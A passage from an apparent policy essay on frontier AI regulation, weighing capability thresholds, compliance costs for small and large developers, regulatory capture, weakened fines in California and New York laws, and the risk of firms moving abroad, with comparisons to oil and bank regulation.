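Open-weight models make this question urgent because they trail the best closed models by only months in skills such as hacking. Rules for frontier developers still help, since these companies usually discover a new danger first and can warn everyone else. Six months' warning is enough to repair much vulnerable software, but it would help much less against a biological weapon, for which a country might need new vaccines and stockpiles.

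Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have a very good answer for what to do if dangerous abilities spread widely. They recommend making essential services more resilient, partly with the help of frontier models. They warn that strict limits on who may own a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation.

A better trigger for regulation would use more than one measure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using computing power as a first screen, then testing for dangerous abilities and considering how the developer will release the model. A small company could then avoid most of the paperwork but would still have to test a model before publishing its weights, which it cannot recall afterward. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to be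 ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

For oil, the gap matters less, because a carbon price needs no threshold.

### Do rules protect the biggest companies?

Large companies can often afford regulation that would ruin small ones. Suppose that complying with an AI law costs $5 million a year. A developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent. A law that covered every developer would therefore help the leading companies stay ahead.

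Singling out large companies addresses the objection that regulation burdens their smaller competitors, because those competitors avoid the compliance costs. But it also gives a company just below the threshold, with $490 million in revenue, a reason not to grow. California reduces this problem by placing basic duties on smaller frontier developers too, so crossing the threshold adds fewer new ones.

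Designation can also benefit a company. Investors may assume that the government will rescue a bank it has called systemically important, and so lend to it more cheaply. An AI developer that hospitals and ministries depended on might gain the same advantage. Bank regulators try to prevent this by making each large bank plan for its own orderly failure. Regulators could similarly require AI developers to show how customers would manage if their models went offline. Anthropic's customers had to manage without such a plan when its models went offline in June.

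### Capture and favouritism

The US Minerals Management Service is a notorious example of regulatory capture by the oil industry. The agency collected money from offshore drilling and also policed its safety. In 2008 government investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and socialised improperly with their employees. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in 2010, the government broke up the agency and gave the two tasks to separate bodies.

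AI regulators will be vulnerable too, because most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or hope to. The laws also became weaker as they moved through the legislatures. California cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. New York had originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but it reduced them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Matching California's law had a legitimate purpose, since it saves companies from following two sets of rules, but California could have achieved the same thing by raising its fines to match New York's.

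The executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory organisation like the one for American stockbrokers, an industry body that writes binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Lawfare argues that careful design can reduce the danger of capture by the industry. Every frontier developer would have to join, and a company could appeal against a decision to the agency and then to a federal court. This would be a large improvement on the September accord, which binds nobody. It would still need an agency able to overrule the industry, and company appeals would not help members of the public who think a rule is too weak.

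Company-based rules are especially exposed to capture because the regulator deals with the same few firms every week. An official with power over five named companies can also punish one that has offended the president, as Transformer suspected in Anthropic's case. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal help prevent both problems. The June order had no published criteria, so neither Anthropic nor its critics could check whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

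### Moving abroad

Strict rules in one country may push business to another. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) warned that American limits on AI releases could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Critics of the Anthropic ban made the same complaint. The objection is strongest against a sudden shutdown, which gives customers an immediate reason to look for a supplier the government can't switch off. A requirement to publish a safety plan is unlikely to push business overseas.

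Governments can also regulate what companies sell in their territory, wherever they make it. The EU's AI rules apply to an American or Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe, and few large companies want to give up that market. Similarly, since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, so a factory gains less by moving to a country with no carbon price.

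An oil company cannot move an oilfield, but it can invest in the next one in another country. A large AI data centre takes years to build and needs scarce chips, but a company can copy a finished model to another country in hours. Market rules also cannot restrain a foreign developer that uses its most dangerous model only at home and never sells it. Controlling such a developer would require an agreement between governments and some way for them to check what happens inside each other's data centres.
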